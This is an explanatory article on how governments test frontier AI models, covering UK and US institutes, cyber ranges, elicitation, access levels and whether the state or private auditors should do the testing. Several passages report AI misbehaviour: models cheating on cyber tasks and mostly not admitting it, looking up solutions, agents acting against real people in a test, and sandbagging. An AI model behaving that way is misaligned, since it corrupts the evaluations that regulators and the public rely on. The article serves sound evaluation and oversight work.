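# Government capacity to evaluate frontier AI models and the risk of relying on a single assessor

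## What a government evaluation of a frontier model involves

A government evaluation of a frontier AI model is a set of tests that a public body runs, or has someone else run, to find out whether the model could help cause severe harm. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. Governments worry mostly that such a model might help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, or act beyond its makers' control. Regulators need an independent way to check a developer's claim that a new model is safe to release, because the developer ran the tests behind the claim, chose which results to publish and earns money from the release.

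A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. An audit is broader and checks a developer's claims, working practices and security, such as whether an outsider could steal the model. Elicitation means using prompts, tools or further training to draw out the most a model can do. Evaluators spend much of their time on it because a model's ordinary answers can badly understate its abilities.

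### The bodies that test

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name on 14 February 2025. Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. It started as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and had become CAISSI by 28 October 2026, when FedScoop published *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). NIST also uses the newest name in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a notice of 24 November in which it asks for comments on a draft about measuring uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system.

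The EU AI Office in Brussels, which the European Commission set up in 2024, supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. METR, a Californian non-profit that grew out of the Alignment Research Center, mainly tests how much models can do on their own. Apollo Research, a London organisation founded in 2023, mainly looks for deceptive behaviour. METR and Apollo are third-party evaluators, meaning they are part of neither the developer nor the government.

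### One evaluation from start to finish

On 1 December 2026, UK AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range to date. A cyber range is a simulated computer network where people or models can carry out attacks without touching real systems. Zero Energy is a useful example because it is recent and UK AISI published both the design and the numbers.

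Evaluators begin with a threat model, an account of who might do harm and how. UK AISI set out its reasoning in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. A government can learn little about risk from a score until someone has worked out how the ability leads to harm. If the worry is an inexperienced attacker, the testers should write the prompts that such a person would write. They need tests of several kinds of hacking if the worry is hacking in general, because the institute had found that performance varied greatly between cyber domains. For Zero Energy, the threat was a model that compromises a fairly secure company network with no human help.

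Next the evaluators choose tasks or build new ones. UK AISI already had 95 narrow cyber tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The tasks cover skills such as reverse engineering and web exploitation. Short tasks are easy to run and score, but a model might manage each of them and still be unable to combine them into an attack, so evaluators also build ranges. An earlier range, The Last Ones, simulated a small, weakly defended company network. It had 32 steps across about 20 machines, with no active defenders. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete it.

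Zero Energy was meant to be much harder than earlier ranges and, unlike them, had no weak path planted for models to find. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that UK AISI took five months to design, build and secure it. The institute worked with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on cyber defence, reviewed the design. For biology and chemistry, evaluators cannot safely ask a model to help make a real weapon, so they use harmless proxies and need domain experts to confirm that success on a proxy is evidence of ability on the real task.

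Evaluators then need access to the model. OpenAI gave UK AISI a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before release, and the institute tested it from 10 to 13 November. The testers ran it without its cyber safeguards, the training and filters that make a public model refuse dangerous requests. This measures what the model can do, but not how much of that capability a member of the public could access, which needs a separate test. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak attempts (prompts designed to get round the safeguards), the first Astra model refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Evaluators also need a secure place to run a dangerous model. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after agents in one test acted against real people.

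Once evaluators have the model, they begin elicitation. The methods in UK AISI's *Early lessons* include rewording prompts, adjusting the settings that control how varied the output is, training the model further on similar tasks, breaking its safeguards, and scaffolding, which means wrapping the model in software that lets it use tools and try again after an error. Raising the token limit can also help. On The Last Ones and a smaller industrial range, raising it from 10 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) to 100 million improved results by up to 59% and required no special skill from the operator. If evaluators tune their prompts on the same tasks they later score, the score comes out too high, so UK AISI uses separate sets of tasks for tuning and scoring.

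A raw score needs something to stand beside it. In the Zero Energy test that was mainly an older model on the same range:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost in model usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Human baselines serve the same purpose and are easier for outsiders to understand. AISI estimated that The Last Ones would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

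The American centre compares models on a common scale. In its preliminary evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K3, CAISI, as the centre was then called, used a scale on which every 400 points mean a tenfold rise in the odds of solving a task. A gap of *d* points multiplies the odds by 10^(*d*/400). If a model with an even chance of solving a task gained 400 points, its odds would rise to ten to one, or about 91%. Evaluators can use the scale to plot a trend across models that were not given exactly the same tests, but a score's precision depends on how many tasks it is based on. Kimi K3's cyber score was based on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, all about developing software exploits, so the centre gave it a wider margin of error than the other scores.

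Someone then has to interpret the results. UK AISI concluded that the Zero Energy results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models reach OpenAI's own "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. UK AISI had written in *Early lessons* that it wanted to set capability thresholds, and decide which results would cross them, in advance. Where no public threshold exists, a government tester ends up using the developer's.

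Evaluators also have to judge how a model got its score. NIST found OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 solving tasks in Cybench, a public set of hacking exercises, by looking up published solutions online. The problem looked general in July 2026. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that UK AISI tested five frontier models on cyber tasks and all five cheated. Most did not admit it when asked. Somebody therefore has to read the transcripts before anyone relies on a high score.

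In the last step, the evaluator reports its findings to the developer and the government. Developers can use the findings to repair their safeguards, and governments can use them to warn people. In this case, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) and told organisations to reassess their resilience. The scope and timing of such reports vary. For GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, CAISI covered capabilities, security and safeguards, and drew on the developer's reported results as well as its own tests. The public read about Zero Energy roughly two weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra.

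### Why a poor result is hard to read

A model that breaks into the network has shown that it can, but a failure could mean that either the model or the testing was too weak. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the Zero Energy range. The model was probably too weak, because the testers got its successors through the same range. If no model had ever succeeded, an outsider would have had much less evidence for deciding between the two explanations.

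Chance can also hide a capability. A model that succeeds in one run out of four would still fail ten runs in a row about one time in eighteen, and an evaluator who stopped there would report that the model could not do the task. An attacker with the same model would need four attempts on average, and could easily afford them at a few hundred dollars each. This calculation assumes that the evaluators' prompts, tools and budget were as good as the attacker's, but UK AISI wrote in *Early lessons* that it had a long way to go before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a motivated actor could.

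A model may also underperform on purpose, or someone may have trained it to fail particular tests. Evaluators call this sandbagging. A tester who sees only the model's answers may have no way to tell sandbagging from inability.

The value of a reassuring result therefore depends on the time, skill and access behind it. UK AISI's early scheme had three tiers of testing. Automated tests took a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting, and gave evaluators little confidence that they had seen the model's best performance. A standard round, with manual elicitation and some expert probing, took one to two weeks. The deepest tier could take several weeks and could include uplift studies, in which people attempt a task with and without the model. A surprising result at one tier was supposed to trigger testing at the next. The scheme's weakness was that a falsely reassuring result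 from the quick tests would not trigger deeper testing, which the institute listed as an open scientific question.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) compares the time evaluators should get with the time they do get. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only the obvious problems, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat the ones that went wrong. The Zero Energy result came from four working days with GPT-6.2 Astra. Four days were enough because the five months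 of building were already done and because the model succeeded every time, whereas failures would have been far harder to interpret.

### Three levels of access

The Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define the term. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access, building on the common distinction between black-box, grey-box and white-box access. Black-box access lets an evaluator send the model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, and white-box access opens the model's full workings. The proposed levels also take into account how much the developer tells the evaluator and how much time the evaluator has.

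| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | What the developer discloses | Time | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query it, including versions without safety training or filters; read its written reasoning | System prompt, broad description of training topics, statements about internal test results, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates, low-risk models |
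| AL2 | Also train it on the evaluator's own data, change how it picks words, see the probability of each word | Also testing methods in detail and the set-up of the model's tools | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Also inspect and alter its internal states, and train it towards any goal the evaluator defines | Also the make-up of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | Step changes, or releases that hang on the result |

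Each additional kind of access helps the evaluator find something it might otherwise miss. Training the model on the evaluator's own data can reveal abilities that prompting does not. Word probabilities let the evaluator measure a tendency directly instead of estimating it from many samples. Access to the model's internal states lets researchers look for signs of sandbagging that don't appear in its answers. These kinds of access are poor substitutes for one another. For example, an evaluator with the whole training set but only black-box access to the model would still struggle to find a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes what the model does.

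Developers limit evaluators' access partly because word probabilities can reveal details of a model's design and a version without safeguards would be dangerous if leaked. Charnock and colleagues answer that developers can keep the model on their own servers, log what evaluators do and limit each person to the access their job needs, as firms in other industries do with their auditors. They think AL2 is feasible today. Their case for AL3 is weaker, because the evidence that white-box access finds more comes from models whose weights are public, and in January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried it on a closed model. They also worked from public documents, so evaluators may get more access than the levels assume.

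Real evaluations do not fit neatly into one row. Testing GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off is AL1 in terms of the model tested, but four working days would be too short for any level.

### Who does which part, and who can stop a release

Testing a frontier model involves at least three jobs, which different bodies can do: developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it. For Zero Energy, a public body led all three, though SpecterOps helped build the range and OpenAI supplied the threshold. FedScoop reported that Scale, a private company, built the DualChem benchmark through a partnership with CAISSI to help government agencies determine the risk models pose in chemistry. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, some of the evidence came from the developer and the government centre did the judging.

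The split matters because each job has different requirements. A good cyber range or chemistry test takes specialists months to build, and several evaluators can then share it. Collecting evidence takes access, computing power and skill at elicitation. Judging that evidence takes independence and sometimes secret information. UK AISI argued for having a state evaluator partly because it can use national security information. A government short of engineers might therefore buy its tests and still make the judgement itself, provided its own staff understand the evidence well enough to notice when it is poor.

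None of this gives the tester power over the release. OpenAI itself rated its first Astra model "Critical" and delayed parts of the release. In the United States, the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The EU AI Act, by contrast, lets the Commission both evaluate a general-purpose model and order its restriction or withdrawal. A country could also split these powers, with one body reporting its findings and another deciding how to act on them. UK AISI judged in *Early lessons* that the science was too young for evaluators to give confident assurances that a system is safe, so whoever makes the decision has to consider how thoroughly the testers looked as well as what they found.

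### Four views on who should test

Some people want regulators to test the most dangerous capabilities themselves, with their own staff and equipment. Others want private evaluators to do the testing under state supervision. Some make a national security argument for giving the work to a single body with access to classified knowledge, which becomes a sole assessor if nobody else is able or allowed to check its judgement. Still others would leave routine testing to developers and outside evaluators, with the regulator stepping in only when they cannot or do not test.

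## The case for regulators testing the most dangerous capabilities themselves

People who want the state to test frontier models usually want it to run only a small group of tests, those that need secret knowledge or deep access to a model and where a wrong answer could lead to many deaths. They argue that a public body should run these tests itself rather than only read someone else's report.

### What the state can bring

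The clearest reason is secrecy. Testing whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon requires asking questions whose answers are classified, and few people at an AI company may be able to recognise a right answer. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* concedes that this makes evaluation "challenging for a private company acting alone". Anthropic therefore turned to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Energy Department responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, whose experts began trying to draw dangerous information out of Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft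 and xAI models* (2026) reported that the US testing centre announced in May 2026 that it would also test models from those three companies in classified environments.

This argument is strongest for nuclear weapons and weaker for biology. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) warn against overestimating the need for security clearances, because many useful biology tests only measure how well a model explains methods or troubleshoots experiments.

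The state also has no commercial interest in the result. A developer profits from a reassuring result, and a third-party evaluator that depends on repeat business has some reason to keep its customers happy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for private audits, points out that outside evaluations typically run under confidential contracts, so regulators can't easily see how much this matters. Public funding removes the commercial pressure, but it doesn't remove political pressure. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISSI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

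Governments can also pass laws that compel companies to give evaluators what they need. Evaluators need data, logs and access to the model, and frontier companies hold most of this, as *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) notes. The EU has made sharing a legal requirement, but the United States still relies on agreements. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that the centre's earlier agreements did not include every frontier company, and that mandatory testing before release exists only in proposed bills. Voluntary access has been fairly generous so far. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that by May 2026 the centre had run more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers had supplied versions with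 weaker safeguards. But a company can withdraw from a voluntary arrangement, and it would be most tempted to do so when it expected a bad result. In the United States, this argument for government testing depends on a power that Congress has yet to grant.

The last reason is that running tests teaches regulators how to judge them. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021) argued that measuring AI would give the public sector people able to analyse it and make governments less dependent on third parties. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for requiring official approval of frontier models, argues that a regulator with its own private tests can check whether a company's experiments are reliable. A developer would find it hard to tune a model to pass tests the developer has never seen. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expects much of the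 most advanced evaluation work to stay inside the companies, but thinks governments need to test each link between a capability and the eventual harm if they are to oversee those companies. This all seems plausible, since people who have tried and failed to elicit a capability know how little a low score can mean. But none of these works measures whether regulators who run tests make better decisions than those who only read other people's results.

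### Testing without the power to forbid

A government can have the skill to test models without the power to block their release. The policy writer Dean Ball argued for this arrangement in Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute* in early 2025, after a White House memo suggested that agencies consider dismissing employees still on probation. Nearly everyone at the institute, which later became CAISI, was on probation.

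Ball held that finding out whether a model could help someone cause a catastrophe is obviously a government's job, even though he opposes heavy regulation and thought the Biden administration had stretched "AI safety" to cover far too much. He answered people who called such risks science fiction by pointing out that OpenAI had just described its own models as close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Anyone who dismissed the risk therefore had to explain why OpenAI was wrong or lying.

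Ball liked that the institute could not regulate, since this removed most of his worries about the political economy of a government safety body. He also thought that measurement had to come before sensible rules. He imagined a hospital's technology chief who wants to buy an AI system for patient records. The state regulator's guidance amounts to telling the hospital to do a good job, because the regulator doesn't know how to measure a good job either. A public institute that published tools for building evaluations could help both the hospital and the regulator.

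Someone who opposes licensing AI models can accept all of this, because a government can find out what models are capable of without deciding who may release them. But a tester without legal power depends on developers for access, and it also depends on politicians. By November 2026 the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

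### Who does the testing in other dangerous industries

Other industries settled the question of who should test long ago, and their answers differ. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine regimes for checking products or security, eight of them American and one European. They revised the paper in August 2025 under the title *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations*. For each regime they recorded whether a public body develops the checks, collects the evidence and judges it. They then looked for conditions that might explain the differences, and found that four of them, which together they call criticality, seemed to matter most:

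- Risk uncertainty is how poorly people understand a risk and how to measure it. Stein and colleagues estimated it from the length of the relevant international standards and the share still in draft.
- Harm to third parties is the damage that could fall on people outside the company and its customers. Their yardstick was the British government's National Risk Register.
- Verification cost is the effort of checking a company's claims, which they judged by how invasive the tests have to be.
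- Information sensitivity is the harm that could follow if the information needed for the check leaked. They took the strictest official secrecy rule that applied.

The next factor was market concentration. A few large firms need fewer checks than hundreds of small ones, so a slow public body has a better chance of keeping up. The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage market shares. Stein and colleagues assumed six frontier developers, two with 25% of the market each and four with 12.5% each. That gives an index of 2 × 25² + 4 × 12.5² = 1,875, and they counted anything above 1,000 as high.

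They also rated public attention and the rarity of the skills needed. They scored high ratings as 3, medium as 2 and low as 1, then averaged the scores for each regime.

| Regime | Average rating | Jobs in which the public body takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 2.7 | Developing, collecting, judging |
| Civil aircraft | 2.4 | Developing, collecting, judging |
| Medical software | 2.3 | Developing, collecting, judging |
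| Large online platforms (EU) | 2.0 | Developing, collecting, judging |
| Cybersecurity of defence contractors | 1.9 | Two of the three |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | 1.9 | Developing only |
| Securities ratings | 1.5 | Developing only |
| Radio-frequency devices | 1.4 | Developing only |
| Company accounts | 1.4 | Developing only |
| Advanced AI (2024) | 1.7 to 2.9 | Limited |

Public bodies do the most themselves where the ratings are highest. Private auditors collect and judge the evidence for radio devices, which are numerous, varied and not very dangerous, and the public body checks the auditors.

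However, the study describes who audits and does not measure whether the auditing works, as Stein and colleagues acknowledge. They assume, following an established theory of governance, that a regime works well when the auditor suits the conditions. The table therefore can't show that state inspectors keep aircraft safe, or that private arrangements are sound. Securities ratings, for example, sit near the bottom of the table, and rating agencies badly misjudged mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. The study also covers only nine cases, and the boundaries between high, medium and low depend partly on how those cases were spread.

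The last row shows that in 2024 frontier AI could have belonged anywhere from just above securities ratings to beyond nuclear plants. One factor, information sensitivity, has since changed. Stein and colleagues rated it low for AI, though possibly high, because few secrecy rules then applied. In June 2026 Executive Order 14409 directed US agencies to build a classified benchmark for the cyber capabilities of AI models. If that factor rises to high and the others stay at their lowest plausible values, the seven ratings total 14 and average 2.0. This is the same average as for the EU's online platforms, where the public body takes part in all three jobs. The calculation is crude because it gives press attention the same weight as mass casualties, and a classified cyber benchmark is little evidence of secrecy in other fields. But the change does make the lowest estimate harder to defend for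 cyber tests.

### The three steps, and two tests that come out differently

From the nine cases Stein and colleagues derived a procedure for deciding who should carry out a particular check.

1. Criticality. If the four factors are high, the work should go to a public body or to an auditor that the public body appoints. A developer should choose its own auditor only where people understand the risk well and the procedure is standard.
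2. Efficiency. The next thing to ask is who has the staff, skill and access, or could build them, and how many checks there will be. A large number of checks that need no sensitive information favours private firms.
3. Suitable auditor. The choice is between a public body, a private auditor appointed by it, a private auditor chosen and paid by the developer, and the developer's own staff. Public bodies can be the most independent and can handle secrets, but they add capacity slowly. Internal staff know the product best and are the least independent.

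A white-box test of whether a model could guide someone through making a biological weapon has no settled method. In 2024 Stein and colleagues described adversarial tests of AI models as still unstandardised. The harm would fall on people who had no say. Checking is expensive because it takes biologists as well as engineers who can retrain the model and study its internal states. The questions may draw on classified work, and a detailed report of what the model got right would help an attacker. All four factors are high, so the tester has to be independent. The second step raises no obstacle as long as only a few companies build such models. The third step leads to a public body or to cleared specialists it appoints. Stein and colleagues imagine a mixed team that also includes senior people from the developer, who know the model.

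Developers or private firms, by contrast, can run routine public benchmarks, and the regulator can spot-check the results. MMLU, for example, is a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from mathematics to law. The questions are public, a program can mark the answers, and the tester needs only ordinary access to the model. Developers run such benchmarks on version after version, so there is a lot of work, but little of it is sensitive. If a company reported a false score for a public model, a rival or a graduate student could rerun the questions and find out.

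These cases differ in verification cost and information sensitivity, which depend on the particular test, rather than in subject matter. Stein and colleagues treat risk uncertainty and harm to third parties as features of the whole industry, so both tests start with the same values for those. A public multiple-choice quiz on virology would go to private assessors, despite its very serious subject, because an error in it is easy to discover, whereas an error in the white-box test might come to light only when somebody misused the model.

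On this basis, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in grey-box and white-box tests of critical risks. They roughly estimate that this could require hundreds of staff in the US or the EU. They would leave benchmarks, and most audits of governance and security, to private firms under public oversight.

### Who should build the test

Thurnherr and colleagues adapted the procedure to the building of tests. This is an extension of the same argument and not independent support for it, since Stein, Trager and Oueslati worked on both papers. They distinguish four approaches:

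| Approach | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| A public body builds the test itself | Independence, security, access to classified information | Expensive; does little to develop outside evaluators |
| A public body builds it with contracted experts | Specialist skill, easier oversight, possible access to classified information | Expensive; needs coordination |
| Outside groups build it with grants | Room for experiment; several groups can repeat each other's work | Weaker quality control and public accountability |
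| The developer builds it | Expertise, low cost | Conflict of interest, weaker oversight |

Thurnherr and colleagues choose between them by first asking who could build the test, given the clearances, skills, money and model access it needs. They then ask which of those candidates would be quick, which are independent enough, and whether the government would notice if the test they built were bad.

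Thurnherr and colleagues also assign the white-box bioweapons test to a public body. They recommend a different approach for an uplift study of whether a model helps people who use only public information about biological weapons. The possible harm is still very large, but building this test requires biology expertise rather than classified material or special access to the model. They would therefore fund several outside groups to build it, and perhaps require developers to build some tests as well, provided that the government could verify those tests. They recommend the same approach for black-box cyber tests.

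The UK has given the state a larger role than that. UK AISI led the work on Zero Energy and brought in SpecterOps to help, which is the second approach in the table. Thurnherr and colleagues do allow an exception when serious harm could come soon and no adequate test exists, in which case they would give the job to whoever can finish it fastest.

### When a regulator should test

Taken together, these arguments give a regulator good reason to run a test itself in four situations.

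- The threat is sensitive. The test needs classified knowledge, or its results would be dangerous in the wrong hands.
- The method is unsettled. Where nobody can yet say what a good test looks like, a regulator has no standard to hold a private tester to. This reason can expire. In aviation, medical devices and nuclear cybersecurity, Stein and colleagues found that public bodies learned from long access to companies' information, wrote more standard guidelines, and over time let private auditors take over some of the work.
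- The regulator doubts a developer's claim. This already happens elsewhere. American regulators of company accounts and power-grid cybersecurity get access to information when they suspect a problem, whereas those in aviation and nuclear cybersecurity can demand it at any time.
- A serious incident has happened. The developer's own checks have then missed something, and its reassurances are worth less for a while.

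The last of these works only if the regulator has prepared. On 3 August 2026 a White House official said that the administration had finalised voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). President Trump had ordered work on AI testing in June, before those disclosures. UK AISI took five months to build Zero Energy, so a government that started designing such a test on the day of a breach would wait about five months to use it.

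State testing also depends on there being few models to test, though this only makes it possible and is not a reason to do it. Caputo warned in January 2025 that many more companies might reach the frontier, leaving regulators unable to cover them all. He suggested that regulators could group similar models together and automate more of the testing. If that were not enough, they would have to reserve their own staff for the sensitive and unsettled cases and stop testing the rest themselves.

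### Could an appointed outsider do it instead?

The argument from criticality shows that the tester should be independent of the developer, but not that the tester should be a civil servant. The first step of Stein and colleagues' procedure allows for either a public body or an auditor appointed by that body, and an evaluator whom the government picks and pays also has no sale to protect.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes appointing federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as third-party assessors. Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for a covered frontier model, one with advanced cyber capabilities, and decides which models meet it. Liu objects that nobody outside the agency is in a position to catch a mistake.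 The research centres already work for the Defense Department and have secure buildings and technical staff. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu accepts that the extra step would take time and resources, but thinks this is manageable.

An appointed evaluator of this sort can have most of the state's advantages. A law could give it the same access as an official. It can be just as free of commercial pressure if the rules also stop it from consulting for the companies it tests; Stein and colleagues note that many publicly appointed auditors have conflicts of this kind. Both arrangements are open to political pressure, since a government that pressures its own testing centre could also decline to reappoint an evaluator whose findings it disliked. Classified material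 is a harder problem. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that some people in private industry hold clearances, but that large-scale work with such material is difficult there, and impossible for the most sensitive material in a few areas of national security. Some nuclear tests, and perhaps a few biological ones, would probably have to stay inside government for that reason alone.

What testers learn is also hard to pass on. If an outside body runs every test, its staff learn what weak elicitation looks like, while the government gets a report. Stein and colleagues warn that the private parties who learn most don't always share it, and cite the auditors in the Enron accounting scandal. They would require auditors to open their information to the public body. That would help, but a regulator would probably learn less from reading someone else's transcripts than from running the test. This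 is a reason for the regulator to run enough of the hardest tests to be able to judge the rest, but not to run them all.

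## The case for private evaluators under public supervision

Many people who want independent testing would prefer private auditors to do most of it, rather than civil servants, with the state examining the auditors. The most detailed version of this view is *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage of the research institute AVERI published with 47 co-authors in January 2026. Under its proposal, auditors would examine a company's models and security, as well as how it uses its own models internally and how it makes safety decisions.

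### Why private auditors

Brundage and his co-authors doubt that governments alone can supply the expertise, staff and speed that auditing needs. Speed matters because a developer may change a model or the software around it at any time, which can make an audit finding misleading within days. They would therefore attach conditions to each finding and withdraw it automatically if those conditions no longer hold. Automated checks would monitor whatever changes often, and a new release or a serious incident would trigger a fresh review. An agency that needs months to fill a post would struggle to keep up with these reviews.

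They also think private auditors could get deep access. Companies already show their secrets to financial auditors, would-be buyers and hired hackers, under contracts that restrict how those people use the information. A developer may well be more willing to open its files to a contractor than to an agency that could later penalise it, although this would matter less if the law required it to give access.

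Using several private bodies would also avoid concentrating oversight in one organization. If one public body does all the auditing, its mistakes and politics affect every result. If five firms share the work, an error by one affects only its own clients, unless the others make the same error.

The staffing argument is weaker than it looks. Private auditors can usually pay more than a ministry and hire faster, but they recruit from the same small group of specialists. *Frontier AI Auditing* itself lists increasing the supply of auditors quickly, without lowering their quality, as an urgent and unsolved problem. Some of its authors also work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that might carry out such audits, which gives them a stake in the proposal.

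### Four levels of assurance

Two audits of the same company can deserve very different amounts of trust, and a reader who sees only the conclusions may not notice. Brundage et al. therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to show how far outsiders can rely on an audit. Charnock et al. proposed three access levels in the same month, but these are narrower and mainly describe what an evaluator can see and do.

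At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly cover one particular system. The paper describes this level as the peak of current practice but also recommends it as the baseline for frontier AI, which implies that many audits fall short of it. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and assess the company as a whole. The paper calls for the few most advanced developers to reach this level soon.

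At AAL-3 and AAL-4, auditors would take still fewer of the company's claims on trust, and at AAL-4 they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Neither level was feasible in January 2026, for technical and organisational reasons. The paper calls on governments, donors and companies to fund the research still needed, and on the leading companies to volunteer for trials.

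Any audit a company can buy today leaves some room for deception. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4, it had to assume for many claims that Anthropic was answering in good faith. METR warned that its methods would not work against a developer that tried to game the review.

### An auditor of auditors

If private firms evaluate AI models, someone has to catch poor evaluations. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002, after the collapse of the energy company Enron, to end the accounting profession's self-regulation. The board registers the firms that audit listed companies, sets their standards, inspects their work and can bar them from auditing those companies. A federal agency has to approve the board's standards.

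The AI version would work similarly. The government would give final approval to the standards, and the non-profit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Because the non-profit would be outside the civil service, it could hire and change its methods at a pace closer to the private sector's.

The state needs far fewer people to inspect a sample of audits than to do them all. But a supervisor that only reads audit files may slowly lose the ability to judge them. Critics of delegated inspection often use the Boeing 737 MAX to illustrate this risk. The design therefore works best alongside a public body that still runs some tests.

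### Licensed private regulators

An auditor reports on a company, while a regulator also sets rules for it. Some proposals would give private bodies both jobs.

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described such a system in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set a target for outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate. It would license private regulators that show they can meet the target, and require every company in the industry to hire one. The regulators would compete on price and method, so one might rely on inspections while another built monitoring software. The government would check whether each regulator's clients met the target, and revoke the regulator's licence if they did not.

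Judging private regulators by outcomes works for harms that happen often enough to count. A government could compare the accident rates of self-driving cars under two regulators within a year or so, but it could not do this for a biological attack that might happen once in decades. Ten years without a catastrophe among a regulator's clients would still be compatible with a yearly risk of up to about 26%, because a risk of that size gives ten clean years in a row about one time in twenty. For the dangers that worry governments most, the state would have to judge private regulators by the quality of their tests, so it would still need officials who understand testing.

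Dean Ball had wanted a government testing institute without regulatory powers. His *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposed letting developers opt in to oversight by a private body that the government authorises and supervises. The body would certify that the developer meets a heightened standard of care. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of the model could not sue the developer for damages. The government could revoke the private body's licence if it behaved negligently, for example by ignoring a developer's breaches.

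Ball prefers publicly supervised private evaluators to a central regulator, partly because AI changes too fast for fixed legal categories. He points out that several thresholds for regulating large models missed the first "reasoning" models, which became more capable through further training after the initial, most expensive stage. He would therefore have evaluators supervise the company and all its models, and he considers it essential to authorise several private bodies so that different approaches can compete. His list of useful safeguards also includes giving models to the government for national security tests before release.

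Both schemes face the danger that companies will choose the most lenient supervisor. The usual example is the rating agencies' failure before the 2008 financial crisis. The threat of losing a licence discourages leniency, but only if the government is willing to revoke the licence of a body that oversees a major developer. Under Ball's version, if a lax body certifies a careless developer, the public loses the protection the certificate was supposed to give and also loses some of its right to sue.

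California has gone furthest towards putting the idea into law. Senate Bill 813 deals with "independent verification organizations", private bodies that assess the risks of AI systems. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, a non-profit where Ball was a fellow, as the bill's source. According to the law firm Pillsbury, certification under the 2025 version might have given developers a defence in court, much as Ball suggested. A later version, analysed by State Assembly staff, would have set up a state commission to write two sets of standards, one for meeting existing law and a more demanding one for emerging best practice.

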